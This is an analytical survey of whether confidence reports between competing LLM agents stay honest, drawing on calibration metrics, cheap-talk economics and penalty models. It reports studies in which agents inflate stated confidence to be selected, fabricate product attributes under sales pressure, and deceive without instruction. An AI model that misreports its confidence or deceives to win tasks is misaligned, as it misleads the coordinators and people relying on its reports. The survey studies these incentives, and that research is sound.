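# Whether confidence reports between AI agents stay honest under competition

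## Confidence reports, conventions and what honesty means here

A confidence report is a number or phrase, such as "85%" or "fairly sure", that an agent uses to state how likely its answer or work is to be right. The agents here are programs built on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and coding assistants, and developers often have several of them work on one task. The agent that gives the report is the sender, and whatever acts on it is the receiver, which can be another agent, a coordinating program or a person. Often a higher report brings the sender the task, more weight in a vote or a payment, in which case the sender gains by reporting more confidence than it has (inflation). If failing at a task is worse for the sender than not getting it, the sender may gain by reporting less confidence than it has (deflation). Long before language models existed, economists,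 biologists and psychologists asked whether a shared way of reporting can stay informative under such pressure.

The simplest use of these reports is routing, in which a program gives the next task or turn to speak to the agent that reports the highest confidence. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited a system in which every agent answers a private poll with a candidate solution and a confidence score, and the top scorer then writes the message that all the others read. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction version, in which an agent's bid for a task is higher when the agent is more confident, cheaper or faster.

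Voting uses confidence reports as weights. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small test in which a single model answered each question sixteen times. An answer marked "very confident" counted as three votes, "moderately confident" as two and "uncertain" as one, and the weighted count beat a plain majority. In debate, agents exchange answers and revise them over several rounds. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) models this by having each agent add its neighbours' answers to a running tally, weighted by the senders' stated confidence, so a report of 0.9 adds three times as much as a report of 0.3.

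In *ReDAct* (2026), a small, cheap model proposes each step, and a larger one takes over whenever the small model's uncertainty passes a set threshold. In *LoMASA* (2026), a system that prepares sales quotes, the final escalation is to a person.

A router only needs the reports to be in the right order, but a rule that escalates everything under 0.7 to a person needs 0.7 to correspond to a known probability of being correct. A set of reports can have either property without the other.

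### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so eight in ten of the answers it marks 0.8 should be correct. Suppose an agent answers ten questions, gives each answer a confidence of 0.6, and gets six right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a receiver decide which answers to double-check. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant report equal to the average success rate is always calibrated.

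The missing property is discrimination, which is how well reports separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the reports are overall. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher report than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose the agent instead reports 0.8 on five questions, getting four right, and 0.4 on the other five, getting two right. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher report in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher report in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

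The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average squared gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A lower score is better. The constant reports score (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and the varied ones score (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²)/10 = 0.20.

| Reports on ten questions, six answered correctly | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
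|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten | exact | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 on five (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | exact | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| The same, with 0.2 added to each | 0.2 too high | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The top and bottom rows have the same Brier score, but the bottom row is far more useful to a receiver, because anyone who knows the agent's habit can subtract 0.2 and recover the middle row. No arithmetic can turn the top row into the middle one. Jiang and colleagues found this asymmetry in real data. Across 23,391 answers to olympiad mathematics problems, the agents reported confidence well above their accuracy. When the researchers used past results to convert each report into a probability, a step known as recalibration, the Brier score fell from 0.302 to 0.208 and AUROC stayed at 0.72.

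The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting what it believes. If an agent believes its chance of being right is q and reports r, its expected score is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when r equals q. This guarantee no longer holds once the report also decides who gets the work.

### What a convention fixes

Using "90%" for answers that are right nine times in ten is a convention. A group that reliably used it for answers that are right seven times in ten would communicate just as well, provided everyone in the group knew. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view.

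Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, retell Lewis's best-known example, which comes from Longfellow's poem about the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming, but Paul Revere, who must organise the defence, cannot. The sexton hangs one lantern for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea, though the opposite code would have worked equally well. Each man gets a payoff of 1 if they use the same code and 0 if they don't, so neither has a reason to depart from whichever code they share. The lanterns get their meaning only from that shared code. Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020), in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, likewise describe a general game in which symbols start out meaningless and acquire meaning as sender and receiver are rewarded together when the action matches the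 state.

Both men want the same thing, and Lewis built that into his definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out in five clauses. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has approximately the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, given that at least all but one do;
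5. everyone would likewise have preferred general conformity to some alternative regularity, had the others followed that one.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the group.

Confidence reporting among agents that compete for work fits clauses one, two and five well enough but breaks clauses three and four. An agent that gains by being selected prefers that all the *others* report by the shared scale while it reports a little higher itself. Lepore and Stone acknowledge that Lewis's account of meaning is weakest here, since agents whose interests diverge may want to hide information, and receivers may reasonably treat their signals as unreliable.

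A convention may still survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a criticism, associated with the economist Robert Sugden among others, that conventions do not require shared preferences. Sugden's examples include tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a cooperative partner. Each player cooperates as long as the other does, and the practice holds even though both are tempted to cheat. But something other than common interest must then sustain the practice, and one has to be able to identify it.

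### Two senses of honesty

In the ordinary sense, a report is honest if it is literally true. For example, the agent believes its chance is 0.7 and reports 0.7. In a second sense, a report is honest if the receiver can work out the agent's belief from it, even if the reported number is different.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) makes a closely related distinction between lying and deception. It defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes what the sender believes, so one can identify a lie without knowing anything about the audience. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. For example, if every letter of recommendation overstates the candidate's abilities and every reader discounts accordingly, the letters contain lies but don't deceive anyone.

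Recoverability requires more than the absence of deception. In what is called pooling, all senders transmit the same message whatever they believe, and receivers ignore it. By Sobel's definition no one is deceived, because no message would have changed anyone's mind, but no one is informed either. It is also harder to say what counts as *deceptive* in intermediate cases. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses whether a hypothetical predator that copies its prey's mating signal still deceives the prey once they have learned to allow for predators and the signal no longer pushes their beliefs the wrong way. By Sobel's test it can, if the predator had another signal that would have left the prey nearer the truth. For confidence reports, it is easier to ask directly how much of the sender's belief the receiver can recover.

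An example with three agents shows the difference. Their chances of completing a task are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and each knows its own chance. A coordinating program gives the task to the agent that reports the highest number.

| Case | Reports | Task goes to | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal truth | 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 | the strongest agent | 0.80 |
| (a) All add 0.1 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | the strongest agent | 0.80 |
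| (b) Only the weakest inflates | 0.80, 0.60, 0.95 | the weakest agent | 0.50 |
| (c) All report 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | one drawn by lot | 0.63 |

In case (a), every report is false but the harm is slight. The reports still rank the agents correctly, and a coordinator that has seen enough results can subtract 0.1 to recover each belief exactly. Until it has worked out the offset, a coordinator that sends anything under 0.85 to a person will wrongly let the strongest agent's 0.9 through, because the true figure is 0.8. Reports also can't go above 1, so agents with chances of 0.92 and 0.97 both report 1 and the coordinator can't tell them apart.

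Two of the three agents in case (b) are truthful, but it has the worst result in the table, with thirty more failures per hundred tasks than under literal truth. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its problem with a diagram of the same situation, in which one agent inflates its confidence and displaces another. Subtracting the three agents' average inflation, 0.15, from every report does not help, because it still ranks the weakest agent first, at 0.80. The coordinator needs a separate record for each agent, which it can build only if agents have stable identities and return often enough.

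In case (c) the reports carry no information. The coordinator can still learn that "0.99" comes true 63% of the time and adjust for it, but the result is a perfectly calibrated, useless number, like the top row of the earlier table. It can also ignore the reports and look at each agent's past results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, advises mixing such a track record into agents' bids in any case. But a track record is an average. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten at algebra and three times in ten at geometry, and the record lumps the two together, the coordinator could have learned which sort of task this one was only from the agent's own report.

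### Where the competition comes from

An AI agent has no money of its own, so "gain" here can only mean whatever its instructions, training or owner favour.

Instructions are the most direct source of honesty. In the simulated marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models play merchants under pressure to win sales or beat a rival. Without an honesty instruction, they invented product attributes in 82–99% of cases under the pressure to win. With one, in any of six wordings, they still did so in 43–93% of cases. Only one wording reduced fabrication substantially. It described a penalty to the merchant's reputation, and it worked only on the stronger models.

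Training can create pressure to win without any such instruction. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models for success with customers, voters and social media audiences, and found that misaligned behaviour emerged even in models explicitly told to stay truthful. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar drift in agents that evolve over repeated contests and whose instructions neither encourage nor discourage deception. The falsehoods in these three studies are sales talk and persuasion rather than probabilities. The studies establish that pressure to win can affect an agent's statements, but leave open how much it affects a stated probability.

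*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) envisions markets in which agents pass tasks to one another, and argues that these markets need trust and reputation to work. If an agent's operator earns a fee per task, the operator has a commercial interest in the agent's confidence reports, whatever the model itself is like.

Many multi-agent systems, however, run inside one firm, which owns every agent and wants only the best joint answer, so the agents may not compete at all. This objection holds for systems like the one that Jiang and colleagues audited for mathematics. Its agents were three copies of the same model, and nothing in the protocol as they describe it rewards a copy for speaking next, so it would be a mistake to call the agents' overconfidence strategic. But common ownership does not guarantee shared interests elsewhere. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies principal–agent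 theory, the economics of delegating to someone who knows more than you and may want something else, to artificial agents, and treats diverging interests as a possibility in any delegation. A developer can easily make agents compete, probably without meaning to, by tuning each one on how often the coordinator picks its contribution.

Selecting agents by confidence also distorts reports when no agent has a motive to misreport. Suppose two agents each have a true chance of success of 0.6, and each independently reports 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. Neither agent is biased, but the higher of the two reports is 0.7 three times in four, so the winning report averages 0.65. Choosing the higher report favors upward errors, so a firm that owns both agents will find the winners overconfident on average.

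### Strategic misreport and mistaken belief

Suppose an agent reports 0.95 confidence and turns out to be right half the time. It may have believed 0.95 and been mistaken. It may have believed 0.5 and reported 0.95 to get the work, which is a strategic misreport. Or it may have believed 0.7, in which case 0.25 of the 0.45 gap is strategic and 0.20 is error. A record of reports and outcomes shows only the total gap. The split matters because recalibration can remove a steady error, but a strategic misreport changes with the payoffs, so a correction learned under the old payoffs becomes inaccurate.

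To distinguish a change in belief from an effect of incentives, an experimenter has to hold the belief fixed and vary only the incentives for the report. Zhou and colleagues did this with six agents built on three language models, across 200 web-search queries. They froze each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different announced incentives. One version was neutral, one rewarded selection, and one added a Brier-type score to the reward for selection. Relative to the neutral version, reports rose by 0.218 on average when only selection was rewarded and by 0.070 when the score also applied. Because the answer and evidence were identical across versions, a change of mind about the answer is a poor explanation for the shift.

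That inference requires the neutral version, because without it one could easily mistake ordinary variation for strategy. Even in the neutral version, reports differed from the frozen confidence by 0.185 on average, up or down, merely because the researchers had asked again.

It is still unclear whether a model told about a payoff is responding to the incentive or obeying what it takes to be a hint. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared deception on instruction with deception under an incentive alone and found that models differ. Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived readily when told to and much less when it only stood to benefit, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models in the reporting experiment, remained highly deceptive without any instruction.

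A harder problem is that the frozen belief is itself a report from the model. If training has already taught the model to overstate its confidence whenever it is asked, the baseline is inflated too, and the experiment records that inflation as belief. Changing the payoffs in a prompt cannot reveal this. Detecting it would require comparing the same model before and after the training that rewarded it for being picked.

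## Theory of costless reports

Economists call messages cheap talk when they are costless to send, non-binding and impossible to check. A confidence report is cheap talk if a coordinator acts on it once and never compares it with the result. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of how much such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things.

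### The model

The sender knows a number, called the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here, the state is the agent's chance of completing a task. The sender sends a message, and the receiver reads it and picks a number called the action. Here, the action is the chance of success on which the receiver bases its plans. The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, called the bias, which both sides know. If the state is ω and the action is a, the receiver loses (a − ω)² and the sender loses (a − ω − b)². The receiver's loss is the avoidable part of the expected Brier score. The message is costless because it appears in neither formula.

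With b = 0.04, an agent whose chance is 0.60 wants the receiver to treat it as a 0.64 agent, but it would much rather be treated as a 0.60 agent than as a 0.95 agent. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employee with a similar preference. She wants her employer to think she is somewhat more capable than she is, because more capable people earn more, but she doesn't want to end up in a job she can't handle.

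Even this small bias rules out full honesty. If the receiver takes reports literally, the 0.60 agent reports 0.64. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.04, the agent reports 0.68, and it can add back any other discount in the same way. Under any code that let the receiver recover every state exactly, the 0.60 agent would send the message for 0.64. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own, so no equilibrium reveals every state when b is above zero. The uniform inflation in the earlier example, where every agent adds 0.1 and the coordinator subtracts it, is therefore not stable among agents with this kind of bias.

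Costless reports can still be informative because, as Farrell and Rabin argue, a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver only ever responds in a few distinct ways, the smallest exaggeration that would change the response may be too large to be worth making.

### From a number to a few words

Suppose the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. Take a cut at t, with an interval of length L just below it and one of length M just above. A receiver that knows only the interval does best by acting on its midpoint, so the two actions on offer near the cut are t − L/2 and t + M/2. An agent exactly at the cut must find them equally good, since otherwise agents slightly to one side would switch messages. Its ideal action is t + b, and its losses are symmetric around that ideal, so t + b has to lie halfway between the two actions:

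t + b = t + (M − L)/4, and therefore M = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest possible number of intervals is therefore −1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

For b = 0.04 the formula gives 3.07, so there can be four intervals. Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, with cuts at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. As a confidence scale, it has room for four words (the choice of words is arbitrary):

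| Report | Agent's actual chance | Receiver acts on |
|---|---|---|
| "hopeless" | 0 to 0.01 | 0.005 |
| "doubtful" | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.095 |
| "possible" | 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.345 |
| "good" | 0.51 to 1 | 0.755 |

An agent with a chance of 0.50 would like the receiver to act on 0.54. The receiver acts on 0.345 if the agent reports "possible" and on 0.755 if it reports "good". Since 0.345 is slightly closer to 0.54, the agent reports "possible". An agent with a chance of 0.52 reports "good" instead. The scale is finest at the bottom, where a report goes against the sender's interest and is easy to believe. It is coarsest at the top, where a coordinator can't distinguish an agent at 0.52 from one at 0.99 because both report "good". For an agent that gains from understating its chance, the scale is reversed.

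The number of intervals falls quickly as the bias grows. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, which uses language models as senders, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate a maximum of seven intervals at b = 0.01, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At 0.25 and above, only one interval remains, so the reports convey no information. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that longer messages or more decimal places don't raise the limit, because it comes from the incentives rather than the channel's capacity.

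The 4b rule depends on the uniform distribution and the quadratic losses, but Crawford and Sobel proved the partition result for a much wider class of payoffs. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* without changing the theorem.

### Coarse reports, accurate on average

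The receiver's estimates in the table are correct on average. Agents that report "good" have chances averaging 0.755, and the receiver acts on that number. The same holds for every message in every equilibrium of the model, because the receiver knows the sender's strategy and always acts on the average state given the message, which already reflects any general inflation. A conflict of interest therefore makes reports less detailed, but it doesn't leave the receiver persistently too optimistic.

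The wording may still be inflated. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, consider a top interval in which every sender announces "the state is 1". As with inflated letters of recommendation, nearly all of these senders are lying, but a receiver that knows about the practice still estimates the state correctly on average. On the scale above, every agent over 0.51 could report "100%" and the outcome would be the same.

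The lost detail hurts the sender too. Since the action is right on average, the sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b². With four words, that comes to 0.0132 + 0.0016 = 0.0148. If the sender could commit in advance to reporting its exact chance, it would lose only 0.0016. It would therefore choose to be honest before learning its chance, but without a way to commit, it will want to shade the number once it knows it.

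### Babbling, and why there are several equilibria

The formula gives the largest number of words possible in equilibrium, and there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number. At b = 0.04 the receiver's average squared error is 0.0132 with four words, 0.0135 with three, 0.0224 with two and 0.0833 with one, so almost all of the benefit comes from going from one word to three. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most words, and they offer this as a reason to expect it.

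The one-word case is called babbling. If the receiver ignores all reports, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and the receiver is right to ignore uninformative reports. Farrell and Rabin stress that this is always an equilibrium, even when the two sides want the same thing, though they find it absurd in that case. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They should therefore believe a claim that only a truthful speaker would want to make.

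Joseph Farrell turned this idea into a test, which Blume and colleagues explain. In the test, a sender can use a new message meaning "my state is in the set X". If the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those whose state is in X, the receiver should believe the message, and the original equilibrium fails the test.

The test rejects babbling when interests coincide, but it also rejects the four-word scale. Suppose an agent announces "above 0.78", and the receiver believes it and acts on 0.89. Agents above about 0.78 prefer that to the 0.755 they get for "good", and agents below do not, so the claim is credible. But once the strongest agents use the new phrase, "good" covers only 0.51 to 0.78 and is worth about 0.65. An agent at 0.75, which wants 0.79, preferred 0.755 to 0.89 but prefers 0.89 to 0.65. It now does better by claiming to be above 0.78, so the phrase, which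 was true when first used, becomes inflated. Blume and colleagues consider it a flaw of the test that no equilibrium passes it in some games. For agents that can coin new phrases at will, this may also be a reason to doubt that a coarse scale would remain stable.

### A sender that only wants the job

Everything so far assumes that the sender does not want to exaggerate too much. Farrell and Rabin show what happens when that assumption fails, using the example of a company, Rayco, that has to place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco considers the two equally likely. Each cell gives Sally's payoff and then Rayco's.

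| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability, version 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low ability, version 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In version 1, a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. In version 2, the demanding job pays better and poor performance is hard to detect, so a low-ability Sally claims high ability. Rayco then has to ignore what Sally says, and its best choice is to give everyone the undemanding job. This earns it 1.5 on average, instead of the 2 it would earn with honest reports. A high-ability Sally loses the most, getting 0 instead of 2, and no message could help her because a low-ability Sally would send it too.

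The argument applies to any sender that cares only about being selected. Such a sender will give whichever report gives it the best chance, whatever its ability. All the reports in actual use must then give the same chance of selection, so the receiver's choice can't depend on them. An agent is in this position if its operator collects a fee per task and loses nothing when the agent fails. In Sally's case, changing only the low-ability sender's payoff for a job it will do badly is enough to restore honesty.

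### Rivals who each know their own chance

Comparing reports from several senders doesn't help the receiver if each sender cares only about being selected and their chances of success are independent, because each will still give whichever report wins most often. *Competitive cheap talk* (Li, Rantakari and Yang, 2016) studies a milder case in which two senders each know the return on their own project and the receiver will carry out exactly one. Both senders care partly about the receiver's success and partly about having their own project picked. All equilibria are again partitions, in which each sender reveals only the range its return falls in. How well the receiver does depends on the total conflict of interest and on how unequal the two senders' biases are.

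In a simple example, two agents compete for a task, and their chances of success are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A success is worth 1 to everyone, and the agent that gets the task also receives a bonus B. Each agent reports "strong" or "weak". The coordinator prefers "strong" to "weak" and chooses at random when the reports match. Switching from "weak" to "strong" raises an agent's probability of selection by 0.5, whatever the other agent reports. The rival it displaces has an average chance of success of 0.5. An agent therefore gains by reporting "strong" whenever its own chance of success plus B exceeds 0.5, so the threshold for reporting "strong" is 0.5 − B.

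| Bonus for selection | Lowest chance reported as "strong" | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 62.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 50.0% |

A coordinator that always chose the better agent would complete 66.7% of tasks, and one that chose at random would complete 50%. Giving agents a private bonus for being selected barely reduces the coordinator's completion rate if the bonus is worth a tenth of a success. Once the bonus reaches half the value of a success, both agents always report "strong" and the reports are useless.

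The outcome also changes if senders can commit to a disclosure policy. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a different family of models, each sender fixes its policy before it learns its own quality and cannot depart from it afterwards. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each sender then discloses more as the number of senders grows, and in the limit discloses everything. An operator that let an outside tester publish its agent's results would come close to this kind of commitment, but an agent that writes its report after looking at the task does not.

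### Experts on the same question

A coordinator might instead ask several agents about the *same* thing, for example whether an answer is correct. If two senders both know the state, the receiver can threaten to do something both dislike whenever their reports disagree. Neither sender then gains by lying if the other tells the truth. Blume and colleagues credit Vijay Krishna and John Morgan with identifying conditions under which this threat makes full honesty an equilibrium, provided the senders' biases are not too large.

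The threat to punish disagreement is hard to sustain. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when the state is a single number, full honesty of this sort requires the receiver to hold implausible beliefs after a disagreement. Language models also disagree routinely. Zhou and colleagues found that even a single model's confidence shifts when researchers repeat the question. A rule that punished every mismatch would therefore mostly punish noise.

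Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that when experts in their model are consulted one after the other, no equilibrium is fully revealing, and adding a second expert biased in the same direction as the first never helps. This is relevant to a common design in which one agent reviews another's answer and both gain if the answer is accepted.

Battaglini also found a much more favourable case, in which the state has two or more dimensions. Suppose two agents both know how likely a piece of code is to be correct and how likely it is to be fast enough. One wants the receiver to overrate correctness and has no stake in speed, while the other wants the receiver to overrate speed and has no stake in correctness. The receiver can ask each agent about the quality in which it has no stake, and neither gains by lying, however large its bias. More generally, each sender's bias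 points in some direction, and the sender and receiver agree along directions at right angles to it. If the two biases point along different lines, the two honest answers together determine the state.

Rivals for a single task don't fit this pattern, even if they know each other's abilities. Agent A wants the coordinator to overrate A and underrate B, and agent B wants the reverse. If each wants to shift the two estimates by equal amounts, their biases lie along one line in opposite directions, and each agrees with the coordinator only on the sum of their chances of success. They can therefore credibly report how hard the task is for the pair of them. But the coordinator needs to know the difference between their chances, which Battaglini's method doesn't supply.

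### What the model leaves out

Blume and colleagues state that their analysis does not explain how players reach an equilibrium, or whether they do. The receiver in the model knows the size of the bias and the sender's whole strategy from the start. A coordinator meeting a new agent knows neither, and until it learns them, inflated reports can mislead it in a way that equilibrium rules out. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite work in which simulated agents that learn by trial and error convey less as the bias grows, but this doesn't guarantee that such agents settle on the predicted scale.

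A language model has learned from human text what "90%" and "fairly sure" usually mean, whereas in the theoretical model "yes" and "no" could be swapped without any effect. Blume and colleagues describe a variant by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which some receivers take messages at face value. If there is no upper limit to the states a sender can claim, there can be an equilibrium in which every sender overstates, experienced receivers infer the exact truth, and credulous receivers are fooled. Probabilities do have an upper limit, so the strongest agents would run out of room to overstate. Learned meanings may also make senders more honest than the theory allows. In laboratory versions of the game, people often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

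Finally, the receiver in the model never learns what the state was, whereas coordinators often get some evidence, such as whether code passes its tests. One failure doesn't show that a report of 0.9 was false, because tasks truthfully reported at 0.9 fail one time in ten, but fifty failures in a hundred such reports do show that something is wrong. If the coordinator then gives that agent less work, the agent has lost work by inflating its reports, and they are no longer cheap talk.

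## Theory of penalties for false reports and of reputation

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a penalty for overstating the sender's chance of success, which grows with the size of the overstatement. The penalty could come from audits that sometimes expose a false claim, from the effort of falsifying evidence or, in people, from a dislike of lying. In the simplest version, an agent whose chance of success is t and who reports m loses k(m − t)² on top of its loss in the original model, where k sets how heavy the penalty is.

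Charging an agent k times its Brier score is equivalent to Kartik's penalty, because misreporting raises the agent's expected score by the squared gap between its report and its belief. This holds if the coordinator sees the outcome and applies the charge whether or not the agent's report wins it anything.

### Why the whole scale drifts upward

If every agent reported its exact chance and the receiver believed it, a small exaggeration would move the receiver's action in the agent's favour and incur almost no penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Agents would therefore exaggerate a little, and the receiver would learn to subtract the excess. The receiver would then underestimate an agent that reported the literal truth, so that agent would have to exaggerate to be read correctly.

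Agents stop inflating their reports further when the added penalty equals the added gain. If the receiver decodes reports correctly, an agent with true chance t gains about 2bd by passing for one whose chance is higher by a small amount d. Raising its report m by d adds about 2k(m − t)d to its penalty. The two are equal when m − t = b/k. With the earlier bias of b = 0.04 and a penalty of k = 0.4, agents settle on reports about 0.1 too high. Inflation is smaller at the very bottom of the scale, because an agent with no chance has no weaker agent to distinguish itself from.

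| Agent's actual chance | Report | Receiver acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.94 |

An agent whose confidence is 0.70 wants the receiver to act on 0.74. If it reports 0.80, the receiver acts on 0.70 and the agent's total loss is 0.0056. If it reports 0.70, the receiver acts on 0.60 and the loss is 0.0196. Reporting 0.90 also gives a loss of 0.0196, this time mostly from the penalty.

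Uniform inflation that the receiver subtracts is stable with the penalty but was unstable without it. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.0132, the lowest achievable with four words and no penalty, to about 0.0001. But the reports still aren't literally honest, because nearly every agent overstates its chance and is penalized for it, although the receiver isn't misled. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this pattern, since adding a Brier-type score to the reward for selection reduced inflation without eliminating it.

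### Why the strongest agents pool at 100%

Each agent has to report a higher chance than agents whose true chance is slightly lower, but reports can't go above 1. In the example, every agent with a chance above about 0.885 reports 1, and the receiver acts on the average chance in that group, 0.94. Kartik proved that some of this pooling at the top remains however heavy the penalty is, as long as the truthful report carries the smallest penalty. A heavier penalty makes the pool smaller. As the penalty approaches zero, almost every agent reports 1, and any remaining information has to come from differences in wording between those reports.

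This is a problem when selecting agents by confidence, because the agents competing for a task may well be the strong ones. If all the candidates are above 0.885, their reports can't be used to rank them.

Even so, a penalty can make otherwise useless reports informative. At a bias of 0.3, reports convey nothing without a penalty, but with k = 0.4 the receiver can recover every chance below about 0.32 exactly. All agents with higher chances report 100%. In this version of the model, reports carry some information whenever b is below k + 1/4, compared with 1/4 without a penalty.

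A coordinator could instead let the agent make the decision. The agent would then choose the action it likes best, giving the coordinator a loss of b², or 0.0016 in the first example. This loss is smaller than with four unpenalised words but larger than with penalised reports. Kartik found that penalised reports are better for the coordinator than handing over the decision whenever k is at least 1/4 and b is below 3/16.

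### Receivers that take reports literally

Inflating a report can hurt the sender even if nobody audits it. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a sender that wants to be overrated by b, where some receivers take reports literally. If the sender inflates too much, these credulous receivers overrate it by more than it wants, which limits how far it inflates. On a scale with no upper limit, the sender inflates its report by b divided by the share of receivers that are credulous.

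With b = 0.04, reports are 0.08 too high if half the receivers are credulous, and 0.4 too high if only a tenth are. Inflation rises because credulous receivers restrain the sender less when there are fewer of them. Inflation of 0.4 would push many agents' reports to the top of a probability scale.

A sender that addresses a large population and cares only about the average response gets the average it wants, t + b. Experienced receivers correct for the inflation and act on t, while credulous ones act on t plus b divided by the credulous share of the population. The sender therefore has no reason to remove its own conflict of interest, whereas in the costless model the conflict hurts the sender too. Kartik and colleagues suggest this as a possible argument for requiring banks to separate investment research from investment banking. With a single receiver that may be credulous, inflation follows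 the same formula, but the sender is worse off the less likely the receiver is to be credulous. This inflation occurs even if the receiver is not credulous, as long as the sender thinks it might be.

### Penalising miscalibration

A coordinator can rarely compare one report with the belief behind it, but it can check whether answers reported at 0.7 are right 70% of the time. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) bases the penalty on that check. Its main example is the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes in the county that includes Chicago and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

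In one of their numerical cases, restated for agents, an agent knows in advance which tasks it will complete, and these are a quarter of the total. The agent wants to be assigned every task. The coordinator gains as much from a completed task as it loses from a failed one, so it assigns a task only if the chance of success is at least 0.5.

Under a very heavy penalty, the agent's best policy is to report "50%" for all the tasks it will complete and for an equal number that it will fail, and "0%" for the rest. These reports are perfectly calibrated. The coordinator assigns half of all tasks, half of those fail, and the coordinator is no better off than if it had assigned none. The agent does as well as a sender in Bayesian persuasion, who commits to a disclosure policy in advance.

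In Kartik's model, a very heavy penalty makes the sender almost completely honest. This differs from Guo and Shmaya's result because Kartik's sender must state its exact chance, while theirs incurs no penalty for a vague statement that is accurate on average. A penalty for miscalibration can therefore make reports calibrated without making them distinguish high chances from low ones.

With half the penalty needed for that outcome, the coordinator can accept only half of the "50%" reports. If it accepted more, the agent would gain by reporting "50%" for more of the tasks it will fail. In another equilibrium, the scale is inflated. The agent reports "100%" for the same mixed group and incurs the penalty, and the coordinator accepts every such report because it knows the true figure is 50%. The agent does equally well in both equilibria.

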